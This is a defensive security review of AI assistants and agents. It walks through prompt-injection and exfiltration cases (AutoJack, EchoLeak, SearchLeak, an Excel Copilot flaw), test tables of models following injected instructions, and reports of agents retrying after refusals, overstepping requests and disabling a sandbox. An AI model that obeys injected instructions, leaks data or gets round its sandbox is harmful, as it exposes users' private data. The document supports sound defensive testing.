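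Automatic labelling can help with a long list of tools, but it makes too many mistakes to be used alone. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, collected 538 tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting assistants to outside tools. Three people labelled 120 of them, and Yan compared their labels with those of a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 5. On 100 tools not used to prepare the classifier, its labels for the main action matched people's labels 90% of the time.

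Yan then simulated rules that banned one kind of action at a time. The classifier let through 14% of the tools of the banned kind and blocked 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the share let through only to 11%, because the classifier was confident about most of its mistakes. The test set deliberately included ambiguous tools, so errors may be rarer on an ordinary list. But the classifier read only names, descriptions and input formats, which can be misleading, so a reviewer should still read the code of any tool that can write or send data, or run code.

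### AutoJack: three flaws that together let a web page run code

On 18 June 2026, Microsoft (2026) published an attack on AutoGen Studio, an interface for trying out AutoGen, Microsoft's research framework for building agents. AutoGen Studio runs a server on the developer's computer that can start MCP tools. The researchers built a small agent that summarises web pages and ran it on the same computer. When a user gave the agent the address of a hostile page, a script in the page connected to AutoGen Studio and started Calculator with the developer's permissions.

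The attack combined three flaws:

1. The server accepted connections labelled as coming from localhost. This was meant to keep out hostile sites in a person's browser, but Microsoft says that pages opened by an agent on the same machine inherit its local identity.
2. The login check skipped the MCP routes because the code behind them was supposed to do its own check. That code had none, so the routes stayed open even when the developer had turned on login for the rest of the program.
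3. The server read the name of the program to start from the connection request and would start any program at all.

A reliable check at any of these points would have stopped the attack. A list of allowed programs is probably the most useful of the three, because it limits what an attacker can start even with a stolen login or a new way of connecting.

Microsoft's explanation of the first flaw does not say why the test page passed the check. A browser normally labels such a connection with the website that supplied the page, so a page from the attacker's site should have failed, even in an agent's browser. The label is weak protection in any case, because an agent that can run its own code can put any label on a connection.

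Microsoft says the attack affected people who built AutoGen Studio from the main branch on GitHub after the MCP feature arrived and before fix b047730. The company found no MCP routes in version 0.4.2.2, the stable release on PyPI (the public store of Python packages). The Hacker News (2026) found the flaw in two PyPI pre-releases, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, although Microsoft had written that the vulnerable part had never appeared in any PyPI release. An ordinary installation does not select these pre-releases, but anyone who asked for one was exposed, and in June PyPI had no fixed version to move to. Microsoft reported no real attacks.

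The fix put the MCP routes behind the normal login check, but developers still need to turn login on because AutoGen Studio can run without it. The server now also stores the details of the program to start and gives the connection a one-time identifier, so a connection request can no longer name a program. Microsoft also advises people who build on AutoGen to keep a list of programs allowed as tools, but it does not mention such a list among the fixes to AutoGen Studio.

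### Tests of seven development tools

Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, tested seven programs that connect models to MCP tools. They put hostile text in the tools' descriptions, which a model reads to decide which tool to call. In November 2025 they connected each program to a malicious test server, made a harmless request such as adding two numbers, and watched what happened. "Partial" means the attack met some warning or limit.

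| Program | Read secret files | Log the user's requests | Show a disguised link | Download and run a script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
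| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

The results don't separate the effects of the programs from those of their models. Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Continue all used Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Cursor chose among several models. The four programs that blocked the script did so because the model refused. The same program might have run the script with a different model, so a "Safe" in that column is weak evidence of the program's own checks. None of the seven programs thoroughly scanned tool descriptions before accepting them.

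Huang and colleagues rank Cline as one of the two most secure programs, although it ran the remote script. A reviewer worried about code execution should give that failure more weight than the three attacks Cline stopped. The table gives one verdict per attack, so it cannot show how often an attack would work. All seven programs have also had a year of updates since.

### Classic web flaws behind a language model

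Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, argue that the model usually carries an attack to an old kind of flaw instead of creating a new one. Of the eight kinds they describe, five have documented cases. These include database injection, command injection and a back-end system's failure to check who was asking, which let a shop's chatbot disclose other customers' orders. They constructed the other three by analogy.

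Their experiment tested one of the constructed kinds, server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests that the attacker could not send directly. They built a concert website whose assistant had one tool, which could fetch any web address. An administration service on the same machine accepted requests only from that machine, so the assistant could reach it but the attacker could not.

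In April 2026 the researchers ran ten trials of each attack on seven models. In the first four attacks, the attacker wrote to the assistant directly. In the last attack, the attacker's instruction was in a concert review, and the assistant's own instructions listed the only addresses it could fetch.

| Model | Find open ports | Read user records | Delete or change records | Same, with no visible reply | Hidden in a review, with address rules |
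|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the address rules, direct attacks succeeded in 143 of 280 trials (51%), and with them, none did. But the rules were only instructions to the model, and the program did not enforce them, so the site's safety depended on the model. Against Llama, the hidden review worked 6 times out of 10 without the rules and 10 out of 10 with them. The ten trials took place in one conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers, so they are weaker evidence than ten fresh attempts.

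The remedy is a narrower tool that accepts only an event number from the assistant. The program should check that the event exists and build the address itself, so the model has no way to specify the administration service's address. The same principle applies to databases. Parameterised queries protect a query that the developer wrote, but they don't help if the model writes the whole query. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend giving such an assistant a read-only database account and checking which tables each query uses.

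Narrow tools and argument checks require more code for each new use. A tool that runs any command is popular because it can do almost everything. Narrow tools work well for an editor, because most of its tasks need only a few actions. They are harder to use for a coding assistant, which has to run programs that nobody can list in advance, so its developers rely more on approval prompts and sandboxes.

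### How often people approve requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which has the largest set of measurements, reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not prove that users are careless.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding task and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

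Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and the company doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the experiment. But even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands when working with their own files, they would still approve more than half of them.

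People did much better in Yan's study, in which 113 adults who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved or blocked each action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. The figure rises to 68% without a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people allowed and many would welcome.

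Several differences could explain the gap between the two studies. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, the session took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the requests should have been refused. A developer who has approved 50 harmless commands in a row has less reason to expect a harmful one.

Asking less often did not help in Yan's study. When a model approved the routine actions and people saw only ten prompts, they blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Their block rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who approved every action individually. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. This comparison is less certain because some of the group joined after random assignment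 had ended. The study also does not rule out a benefit from fewer prompts in long sessions, since 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage to files by assistants and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, and some reports involved both problems.

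### When a prompt is worth showing

The best evidence in favour of prompts is that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of individual requests. Part of the difference may be that plans are more often wrong. But plans also describe the work in terms the user can judge, while *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. A prompt could instead describe the command's effect, such as "Delete 14 files from Invoices, with no way to restore them", so that the user can judge whether to allow it.

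*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing in the approval prompt whether the user can undo an action, and giving stronger warnings when they cannot. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes letting low-risk actions proceed, asking about risky ones and forbidding some entirely. It also recommends checkpoints, so that users can reverse a mistake they approved. Assistants often try another way to do the same thing after a refusal, so a program should block the unwanted effect as well as the particular command.

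*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes scientific computing software whose assistant can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It must ask before submitting a computing job or writing elsewhere in the user's home folder, where a change to the command shell's startup file or the assistant's own settings could loosen its permissions. The weak point is the project folder, which can contain scripts that the assistant edits without asking and that run later. A code editor that adopts these rules should treat changes to build scripts and task settings as commands.

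### Sandboxes and separate accounts

A sandbox limits the damage even when the user approves the wrong thing, and it reduces the number of prompts. OpenAI engineer Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Windows users of Codex once had to approve nearly every command or allow them all. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's own use.

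According to InfoQ (2026), Codex on Windows now combines a sandbox with two local accounts that it creates, one for commands that work offline and another for those that need the network. Both accounts have restricted permissions, and firewall rules control their connections. Commands cannot change the folders where Git, the version control program, keeps its records. OpenAI recommends this mode and offers a fallback that runs commands with a restricted form of the user's own permissions.

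A sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections. Anthropic explains that an assistant with unrestricted network access could send out the user's keys, and one with unrestricted file access could change the files that keep it confined. The reviewer also needs to know which parts of the program the sandbox covers. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but Anthropic's documentation says that the file tools and MCP servers run directly on the user's computer. Running the whole program in a container or virtual machine confines those too.

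Functions that move data across the boundary need particular care, as the file-copying tool in Semantic Kernel showed. The assistant must also be unable to turn off the sandbox, as Cursor's behaviour in the embedded browser study showed.

Microsoft recommends running AutoGen Studio under a low-privilege account and giving the browsing agent a different identity from the developer's. A separate account would not have stopped AutoJack, because the page could still have started a program, but the program would have had only that account's permissions. It could not have read the developer's files if Windows kept them private. A separate account helps only if it holds few secrets. If the developer copies their cloud password into it, an attacker can take the password.

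Testers can check all these limits by replacing the model with a short script that sends tool calls directly to the program, so they don't have to persuade a model to misbehave. The script should try to save a harmless marker file outside the document's folder, fetch an unlisted address on the tester's own server, and run a command that only writes to a log. If the marker file, the request or the log entry appears without an approval prompt, that limit has failed. The developer can repeat the test with each release.

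## Tracing how private data can leave

An assistant that cannot run commands or save files can still leak private data, because merely displaying its reply may send a web request. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives three conditions for theft through an assistant:

- It has access to private data.
- It reads content that an attacker may have written.
- It has a way to send data out.

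Offline programs often already meet the first two conditions described by Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection": access to private data and exposure to untrusted content. A finance department's spreadsheet program, for instance, opens both the salary file and a price list that a supplier emailed. If that program gained an assistant that ran entirely on the computer, hidden text in the price list could mislead the assistant, but the assistant couldn't send the salaries anywhere. Network access supplies the third condition, a way to send data out, even if the developer added it only to show pictures.

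One tool can meet all three conditions. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read bug reports that anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes that outsiders could see. The conditions can also be met at different points in a conversation. If a user asks about the price list and then about salaries in the same conversation, the model's input contains both. A reviewer should therefore check the conditions across the whole conversation, including any saved history that the program sends back to the model.

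Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft. Willison observes that vendors usually try to remove the third, the ability to send data out, by blocking the route that a researcher has reported. This is understandable, since an office assistant is of little use without private data and most people have to open files from outside. But a connected program has many other routes that remain open.

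### The exits and a test for each

| Exit | How data leaves | What the user has to do | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Private text is part of the address | Click | Show a reply with a link to the tester's server, and see whether the program removes or blocks it |
| Automatically loaded image | Private text is part of the image's address | Nothing | Show a reply with an image on the tester's server, and watch for a request |
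| Web request by a tool | The address, the data sent with it or the words of a web search | Nothing, unless the program asks | Have a script request an unlisted address |
| Message | The text, subject, attachment or invitation | Nothing, unless the program asks | Have a script write to a test account outside the organisation |
| Synchronised file | The assistant saves text in a folder that other people share | Nothing, unless the program asks | Save a marker file and look for it from a second account |
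| Forwarding service | An allowed site fetches whatever address it receives | Depends on how the request starts | Find each allowed site's functions that accept an address, and give them the tester's |

The tester puts a unique phrase in a private file and looks for it at the receiving end of each route by which data can leave. As with tool calls, the tester should first replace the model, here with fixed replies that use every form of link and image the program can display. The tester should also send these replies in small pieces, as a real model would, and watch for network requests before each reply is complete.

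Failing to find a phrase is weak evidence of safety if the tester searched only for its exact spelling, because an attacker can have the assistant encode the text or split it across several requests. The tester should therefore treat any unexpected request as a failure, whatever it contains. This includes name lookups, which use the internet's directory to find a server's numerical address. The server's name can contain stolen text, and the lookup may go out even when a firewall blocks the connection that follows.

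An AI assistant's browsing tool can be used to send out private data. Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* includes PromptArmor's demonstration of such an attack on Antigravity, Google's code editor. A web page presented as an integration guide contained instructions hidden in one-pixel type. The assistant followed them, collecting credentials and code from the developer's workspace and sending them out by visiting a malicious site with its browsing tool. A rule limiting which sites the tool could visit would have stopped the data from being sent.

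Messages can leak data even when they stay inside the organisation. Many chat programs fetch any posted link to show a preview. If the assistant posts a link to an attacker's server with private text in the address, fetching the preview may send that text to the attacker before anyone clicks. The test for messages should therefore include a link to the tester's server.

### EchoLeak: one email and four filters

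EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. Aim Security discovered it in January 2025. Ravia (2025), of Aim's research team, explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that Copilot answered questions by searching the user's mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats, and passing relevant material to the model. Although only employees could use Copilot, anyone could email them, so text from outsiders ended up in the same searchable collection as private text.

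The attack began with one email, which stayed in the mailbox until the user asked Copilot about a related subject. Aim made retrieval more likely by including sections on several common office topics. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, writes that Copilot scanned emails in the background, whereas Ravia says it retrieved the email in response to a question. "Zero-click" here means that the victim didn't have to open the email or click anything, though they did have to use Copilot.

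Four filters stood between the email and the attacker's server:

1. **A prompt injection classifier** checked content before it reached the model. Aim worded the email as instructions to the person receiving it and never mentioned an AI, so the classifier let it through. Ordinary business email is full of requests to the recipient, and a classifier strict enough to block them all would be unusable.
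2. **A link filter** removed outside links from Copilot's replies. Markdown has a less common form of link that gives the label in one place and the address in another, and the filter missed it. The developers should have converted the reply to its final form first, then checked every address in the result.
3. **An image filter** had the same gap. This was more serious, because a browser loads an image as soon as it appears. The hidden instructions made Copilot put private data into the image's address, so displaying the reply was enough to send the request.
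4. **A content security policy** told the browser which sites the page could load images from. It correctly refused the attacker's server, but it allowed many Microsoft domains, including one used by Teams.

The last step used a service on the Teams domain that would fetch any web address it received. The policy allowed the browser to request the image from Teams, and Teams then requested the attacker's address, which contained the private data. Aim had earlier found a similar service in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but an attack through it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

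Willison (2025) calls the Teams address an "open redirect", which would mean that Teams sent the browser on to the attacker's server. Ravia describes Microsoft's server as making the request itself. A content security policy controls only the browser's requests, so it cannot stop a request made by a server. A reviewer who checks the allowed sites only for redirects would miss a service that makes such requests.

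The victim had little chance of noticing the attack. Copilot normally lists the sources of an answer, but the attacker had asked the email's "recipient" not to mention it, and Copilot left the email off the list. According to Ravia, the attack could take anything in the model's context, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had retrieved for the conversation.

#### The fix, and whether anyone used the flaw

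Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025, found further problems in May and took five months in all. He considered that a very long time and attributed it partly to how new this kind of flaw was. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the final fix to May. Microsoft applied it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim and Microsoft made the flaw public on 11 June.

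Reddy and Gujral mention that Copilot now strips embedded images and the less common kind of link from outside content before the model reads it. They add that Microsoft's patches reportedly introduced options to keep Copilot from using external communications in certain contexts. They worked only from public material, and neither they nor Ravia specifies those contexts or says whether Microsoft also restricted the Teams service.

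No one has reported a real attack. Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any customers, and Aim knew of none affected. Microsoft was in a good position to check because the stolen data would have passed through its service, but it did not explain in its statement how it checked.

Reddy and Gujral also list eight defences and the steps of the attack that each should block. The list is theoretical. One sentence refers to "our tests", but the limitations section makes clear that they ran no experiments. They expect a strict content security policy to block both the automatic image and the forwarding. That would work only if none of the allowed sites fetched addresses for other people, and checking this takes much more work than writing the policy.

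### CVE-2026-26144: a spreadsheet flaw with few public details

On 10 March 2026 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Excel with a similar result. GCVE's *Microsoft Excel Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's advisory in a public database, classes it as cross-site scripting. An attacker could use it to make Copilot's Agent mode send data through "unintended network egress", without the user clicking anything. The flaw affected Microsoft 365 Apps for Enterprise, and customers had to install an update.

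Microsoft's advisory rules out one route, the Preview Pane, which shows a file without opening it. It does not explain how the victim had to interact with the spreadsheet, which data Copilot could send, or where the data went. Microsoft and the US vulnerability database disagree about whether the victim had to do anything, which affects the flaw's severity score. TrendAI ZDI's *The March 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) describes the underlying bug as simple but made serious by the assistant. It suggests that the leak was probably limited to what the logged-in user could access, but presents this as a guess.

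The missing details also leave the model's part in the attack unclear. TechRadar's *This 'fascinating' Microsoft Excel security flaw teams up spreadsheets and Copilot Agent* (2026) describes the attack as including indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft's advisory does not mention. The script may have given the model text containing malicious instructions, or it may have called the assistant's functions directly. Training a model to ignore injected instructions would help only in the first case.

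Whoever discovered the flaw may never publish an account of it. The advisory credited "Anonymous", while STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26144* (2026) lists Microsoft's own Office Security Team as the finder. Microsoft reported no real attacks. The day after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded none, in an entry that GCVE's *CVE-2026-26144* (2026) includes.

Alex Vovk of the software company Action1 advised organisations that could not update at once to restrict Office's outbound traffic, monitor Excel's network requests and turn off Copilot Agent (summarised in Ground News' *Critical Microsoft Excel bug weaponizes Copilot Agent*, 2026). Turning off the agent was the most reliable of these measures, because nobody outside Microsoft knew which destinations to block.

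### SearchLeak: one click on a genuine Microsoft link

SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) affected the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. Its discoverers explain it in Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June. The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's own site, so tools that block links to suspicious sites had no reason to object. Three weaknesses then combined:

1. The link contained text for the search box. Copilot treated that text as a request from the user and acted on it immediately. If the page had filled in the box and waited for the user to press Enter, the click alone would have done nothing.
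2. Copilot neutralised images and other web code in its replies, but only after it had finished writing. While the reply was still arriving, the browser displayed an image and sent a request for it.
3. The content security policy allowed Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's image search fetches a picture from any address it receives, so it passed the request on to the attacker's server.

Varonis' published example steals the subject line of one email, which can expose a security code because some services put codes there. Varonis says the same method could reach email text, meeting details and files, since Copilot searches with the user's own permissions.

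The second weakness affects any program that shows a reply word by word, as Notepad now does. Varonis recommends cleaning the output when it is displayed. In practice, the program must hold back each link or image until it has checked the complete address. Users notice little difference, because plain words can still appear immediately.

The third weakness was visible a year earlier, when Ravia's 2025 article published the list of sites from which Copilot's page could load images, including Bing. Microsoft had closed the route that Aim reported, but an attacker could still send data out through another site on the list. After an incident like EchoLeak, a developer should test every allowed site for forwarding, and repeat the test when adding a new one.

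Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, reports no exploitation and says the company had fully dealt with the flaw on its servers. It classifies the flaw as command injection and does not describe the three stages or the fix for each. Varonis had previously found that links could start requests in the consumer version of Copilot, and was surprised that the method also worked in the enterprise version. It soon found another flaw involving a crafted link, which Microsoft patched in August, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary.

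| | EchoLeak | CVE-2026-26144 | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Email | Scripting flaw in Excel | Link to a Microsoft site |
| Victim's part | Ask Copilot a question | Disputed | Click once |
| Way out | Image request forwarded by Teams | Not published | Image request forwarded by Bing |
| Fix | On Microsoft's servers | Update that customers install | On Microsoft's servers |
| Real attacks reported | None | None | None |
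| Most detailed account | Discoverer | Microsoft | Discoverer |

### What a cloud assistant sends in normal use

In all three cases, data could reach someone whom neither the user nor the organisation had chosen. A cloud assistant also sends private text to its provider whenever it works as designed. Intended and unintended transfers can look alike on the network because both are encrypted connections from the same program. A reviewer should list the intended transfers first, so that any others stand out.

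A single request to a cloud assistant can include:

- the user's question and the selected text
- surrounding text or other open files
- documents, emails or web pages that the program retrieved
- earlier messages in the conversation
- results from tools
- account details, the time and the computer's network address

Users tend to think only of the first item. To answer a question about a project, Microsoft 365 Copilot may use emails, chats and files that the user has forgotten. Much of that material is already in Microsoft's cloud, but when an offline editor gains a cloud assistant, a document may leave the computer for the first time.

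The provider may keep several copies of a user's data. Users can see their conversation history, but there may also be logs for finding faults or misuse, temporary copies of uploaded files, search indexes, backups, and reports that users send when they rate an answer. If the assistant searches the web or uses another company's model, the search provider or model company may receive part of the request and keep its own records.

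Providers usually make separate promises about whether they train models on the data, how long they keep it, which staff and subcontractors can read it, and in which countries they process it. A provider that promises not to train on documents may still keep them. Microsoft says that it does not store Notepad text or replies after processing, which is a stronger promise about retention, but it counts AI credits, so it presumably keeps some record of use.

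The data protection terms depend on the account. An employee who signs in with a personal account may get consumer terms instead of the employer's contract, even in the same program on the same computer. Add-ins and connected services may have their own terms. A contract is more reliable than a support page, which the provider can rewrite at any time. For confidential work, the reviewer should ask for the retention period and its exceptions in writing, which commonly include investigations of misuse and legal orders to preserve data.

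To check what the program sends, a tester can route its traffic on a test computer through a tool that decrypts and records it. The tester can place one unique phrase inside the selected passage and another just outside it, then check which phrases appear in the recording. The same method shows whether closing a document removes its text from later requests. If the program sends only a file's identifier and the provider's server retrieves the text, the recording will not show that text, and the developer has to list what the server retrieves.

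Nobody outside the provider can test deletion in the same way. A conversation may disappear from the user's screen but remain in a log or backup, so the reviewer has to rely on the contract and any independent audit. Even a provider that keeps every promise about storage can have a flaw like EchoLeak. Saved history makes such a flaw more damaging, because an injected instruction can collect old conversations as well as the current one. Shorter retention therefore also limits how much an attacker can steal.

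### Closing the exits, and what each control breaks

| Control | What it stops | What it breaks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress control | Connections to unlisted addresses | Web research, previews of new sites, add-ins, package downloads | Theft through a listed service |
| Blocking remote images | Requests that start when an image appears | Logos, online charts, pictures in newsletters and project pages | Links, tool requests and messages |
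| Link checks | Clicks that carry private text to unapproved sites | Shared documents, saved searches, password resets, sign-in pages | Approved sites that forward requests |

#### Egress control

The safest rule is to block every connection except those on a short list. An editor with a cloud assistant may need to reach only the assistant's service, the update server and a sign-in page. The operating system, the sandbox or the company's network should enforce the list, because an attacker who gains control of the program could switch off a rule inside it. A short list, like narrow tools, works better for an editor than for a coding assistant, which has to download packages and read documentation from many sites.

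Allowlist entries need to be narrow. Copilot's image policy allowed every address ending in sharepoint.com, and any organisation can have a site there. Aim's first route used a SharePoint site that belonged to the attacker. Listing only the company's own site would have closed that route, but it would also have blocked images from partners' sites.

A company's own egress rules could not easily have stopped EchoLeak or SearchLeak, because the attacks sent traffic from the company only to Microsoft. The user's browser contacted Teams or Bing, and a Microsoft server then contacted the attacker. Blocking Teams or Bing would have interrupted the attack, but also much of the staff's normal work. Ravia likewise judged that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator's setting could have prevented EchoLeak. With a cloud assistant, the provider has to control what its own servers will fetch.

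#### Remote images

A program can show a placeholder and load a remote image only when the user asks. This is a reasonable default for documents from strangers, but people who read illustrated newsletters or project pages all day will soon want to turn it off. A less disruptive rule blocks remote images only in the assistant's replies, where an editor rarely needs them. The program must then keep blocking those images when the user inserts a reply into the document, or they will load there.

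Fetching images through the developer's own server hides the reader's network address, but the server still requests the full image address, so any stolen text in it still leaves. Reddy and Gujral propose a signed proxy, which fetches only addresses that carry a valid, short-lived signature. The program could sign the image addresses that were already in the document and refuse any that the assistant composed.

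That greatly reduces what an attacker can take, but some data can still get out. Suppose a hostile document lists 64 image addresses, all on the attacker's server, and the assistant can choose which ones to display. Each choice of one image conveys log₂ 64 = 6 bits. A six-digit security code contains log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9 bits, so four choices are enough to reveal it. The program can prevent this by loading all the document's images, or none of them, before the assistant reads anything private.

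#### Link checks

A link check can limit destinations, remove the part of an address that usually carries data, or show the user the full address and ask for approval. Removing that part breaks many ordinary links, including those that open a shared document or reset a password. It also doesn't stop every leak, because an attacker can put the stolen text in the server's name or in the part of the address that looks like a folder name.

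Showing users a link's address helps against a crude attack, but few people can tell whether a long string of characters is an ordinary document identifier or their own encoded data. Varonis advises users to inspect links before clicking, but SearchLeak's link led to a real Microsoft site. The program is better able to check links than the user because it can track whether the user, the document or the assistant supplied the address. It can also refuse links that the assistant built from private text.

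The link checker must not leak private data itself. Reddy and Gujral recommend following redirects before displaying a link, to find out where it leads. But if the address already contains private text, following it sends that text to the attacker. The program should first decide from the address alone whether any request is acceptable, and follow redirects only for links that pass. A tester can confirm this order by displaying a link to an unapproved test server, without clicking it, and checking that the server's log stays empty.

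## Choosing a design that exposes less

Egress control, image blocking and link checks all limit what users can do, because each restricts a program that already has private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. A team still planning the feature has five main options for a design that combines fewer of these three things.

| Choice | Security gained | What users lose | Cost to the developer |
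|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the feature out | No new entry or exit points | The feature | Customers who wanted it |
| Ship it as a separate program | People who don't install it keep the old attack surface | Convenience, since they have to switch programs | Two programs to maintain |
| Keep it off by default | People who never turn it on are exposed to much less | A minute spent finding the switch | Fewer users, and an off switch that really stops the code |
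| Run the model on the device | The provider never receives the text | Speed or quality, or the whole feature on older computers | Shipping and updating a model for many kinds of hardware |
| Use a cloud assistant with limits | A successful injection can do less | Tasks that need the forbidden actions | Policies, approval screens and extra model calls |

### Leaving a feature out or shipping it separately

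A team should decide on each feature separately. In the invented editor, links, previews and the updater together added more to the attack surface than the assistant did. The team could keep the updater, which delivers security fixes, and leave out web previews, which few people need for writing.

Putting network access and the assistant in a separate program protects people who don't install it. People who do install it benefit less, unless the operating system gives the new program its own permissions. If both programs share a settings folder, an attacker who takes over the connected one may be able to change how the offline one behaves. Downloaded files should open in the offline program by default, so that a hostile file reaches the assistant only if someone opens it in the connected program. Users then have to copy text into the connected program for the assistant to rewrite, which is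 inconvenient but lets them choose which passage it receives.

If the feature ships inside the main program, the team has to decide whether to turn it on by default. Turning the assistant off should do more than hide a menu. The program should then open no connections, listen on no ports and keep no login token for it. A tester can check the first two by turning the assistant off and watching the program's traffic and ports during ordinary work.

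### What Office macros show about defaults

Macros are small programs inside documents, and criminals used them for years to install malware. Office used to show a warning with an "Enable content" button, so an attacker only had to persuade the reader to click it.

Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes a 2022 change to Office on Windows. Windows attaches a hidden label, the Mark of the Web, to files from the internet. Office now blocks macros in files with that label and shows a banner with no button to enable them. The user can still tick "Unblock" in the file's properties. Macros also run if the file is in a trusted folder, a trusted publisher signed them, or the user had already enabled them in that file before the change.

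Microsoft's default block on Office macros from the web reached preview users on 12 April 2022. Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* (2022) reports that Microsoft withdrew it from the main release after user feedback, then brought it back on 27 July. Companies on the slowest update schedule received it in January 2023.

The security company Proofpoint counted the methods in email attack campaigns from October 2021 to June 2022. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) gives these changes:

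| Attachment | Change in number of campaigns |
|---|---|
| Documents with macros | Down about 66% |
| Container files and Windows shortcuts together | Up nearly 175% |
| ISO files (disk images, one kind of container) | Up more than 150% |
| Windows shortcuts (LNK files) | Up 1,675% |

The measured period ended almost a month before the block reached most customers, so the block cannot explain much of the 66% fall. Microsoft had announced restrictions on older Excel macros in October 2021 and on the main kind in February 2022, and attackers probably switched methods early in response. The activity of a single group can also affect the count. Campaigns using the older Excel macros jumped in March 2022, probably because the group that spreads the Emotet malware was unusually active. The huge percentage increase for shortcuts suggests they started from a very low number.

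Later figures are better evidence that the block worked against macros. CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft’s decision to block macros* (2023) reports that macros had "barely made an appearance" in Proofpoint's data for early 2023.

Attackers tried several replacements. Container files such as ISOs worked well at first because Windows put the Mark of the Web on the container but not on the document inside it, so Office did not treat that document as a download. Microsoft closed part of this gap in November 2022, and prominent criminal groups then used ISO files much less. The use of shortcut files peaked in June and September. Between June and October, attackers also turned to HTML smuggling, in which an attached web page assembles the malware in the victim's browser. From December, some groups sent PDFs, usually containing a link.

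Computer Weekly's *MS macro-blocking has forced cyber criminals to innovate* (2023) reports that Proofpoint's researchers found no single method that had replaced macros. In more recent Proofpoint data, reported in TechRadar's *Malicious URLs and phishing scams remain a constant threat for businesses*, phishing emails with links outnumbered those with attachments by four to one. ClickFix attacks, which trick people into running a harmful command themselves, rose 400% in a year.

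Blocking macros by default took away an easy, reliable method of attack, and attackers had to keep experimenting. It is unclear how much total harm fell, because Proofpoint counted campaigns by method rather than infected computers. For an editor, the evidence supports keeping a risky feature off and making it hard to turn on from a hostile document. An assistant that anyone can enable with a button above the open file would have the same weakness as the old macro warning.

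### On-device and cloud models

A model on the user's own computer can summarise a document without sending it to a provider. That removes the provider's logs, backups and staff from the threat model. Running the model locally does not stop prompt injection, because the model still processes any instructions hidden in the document.

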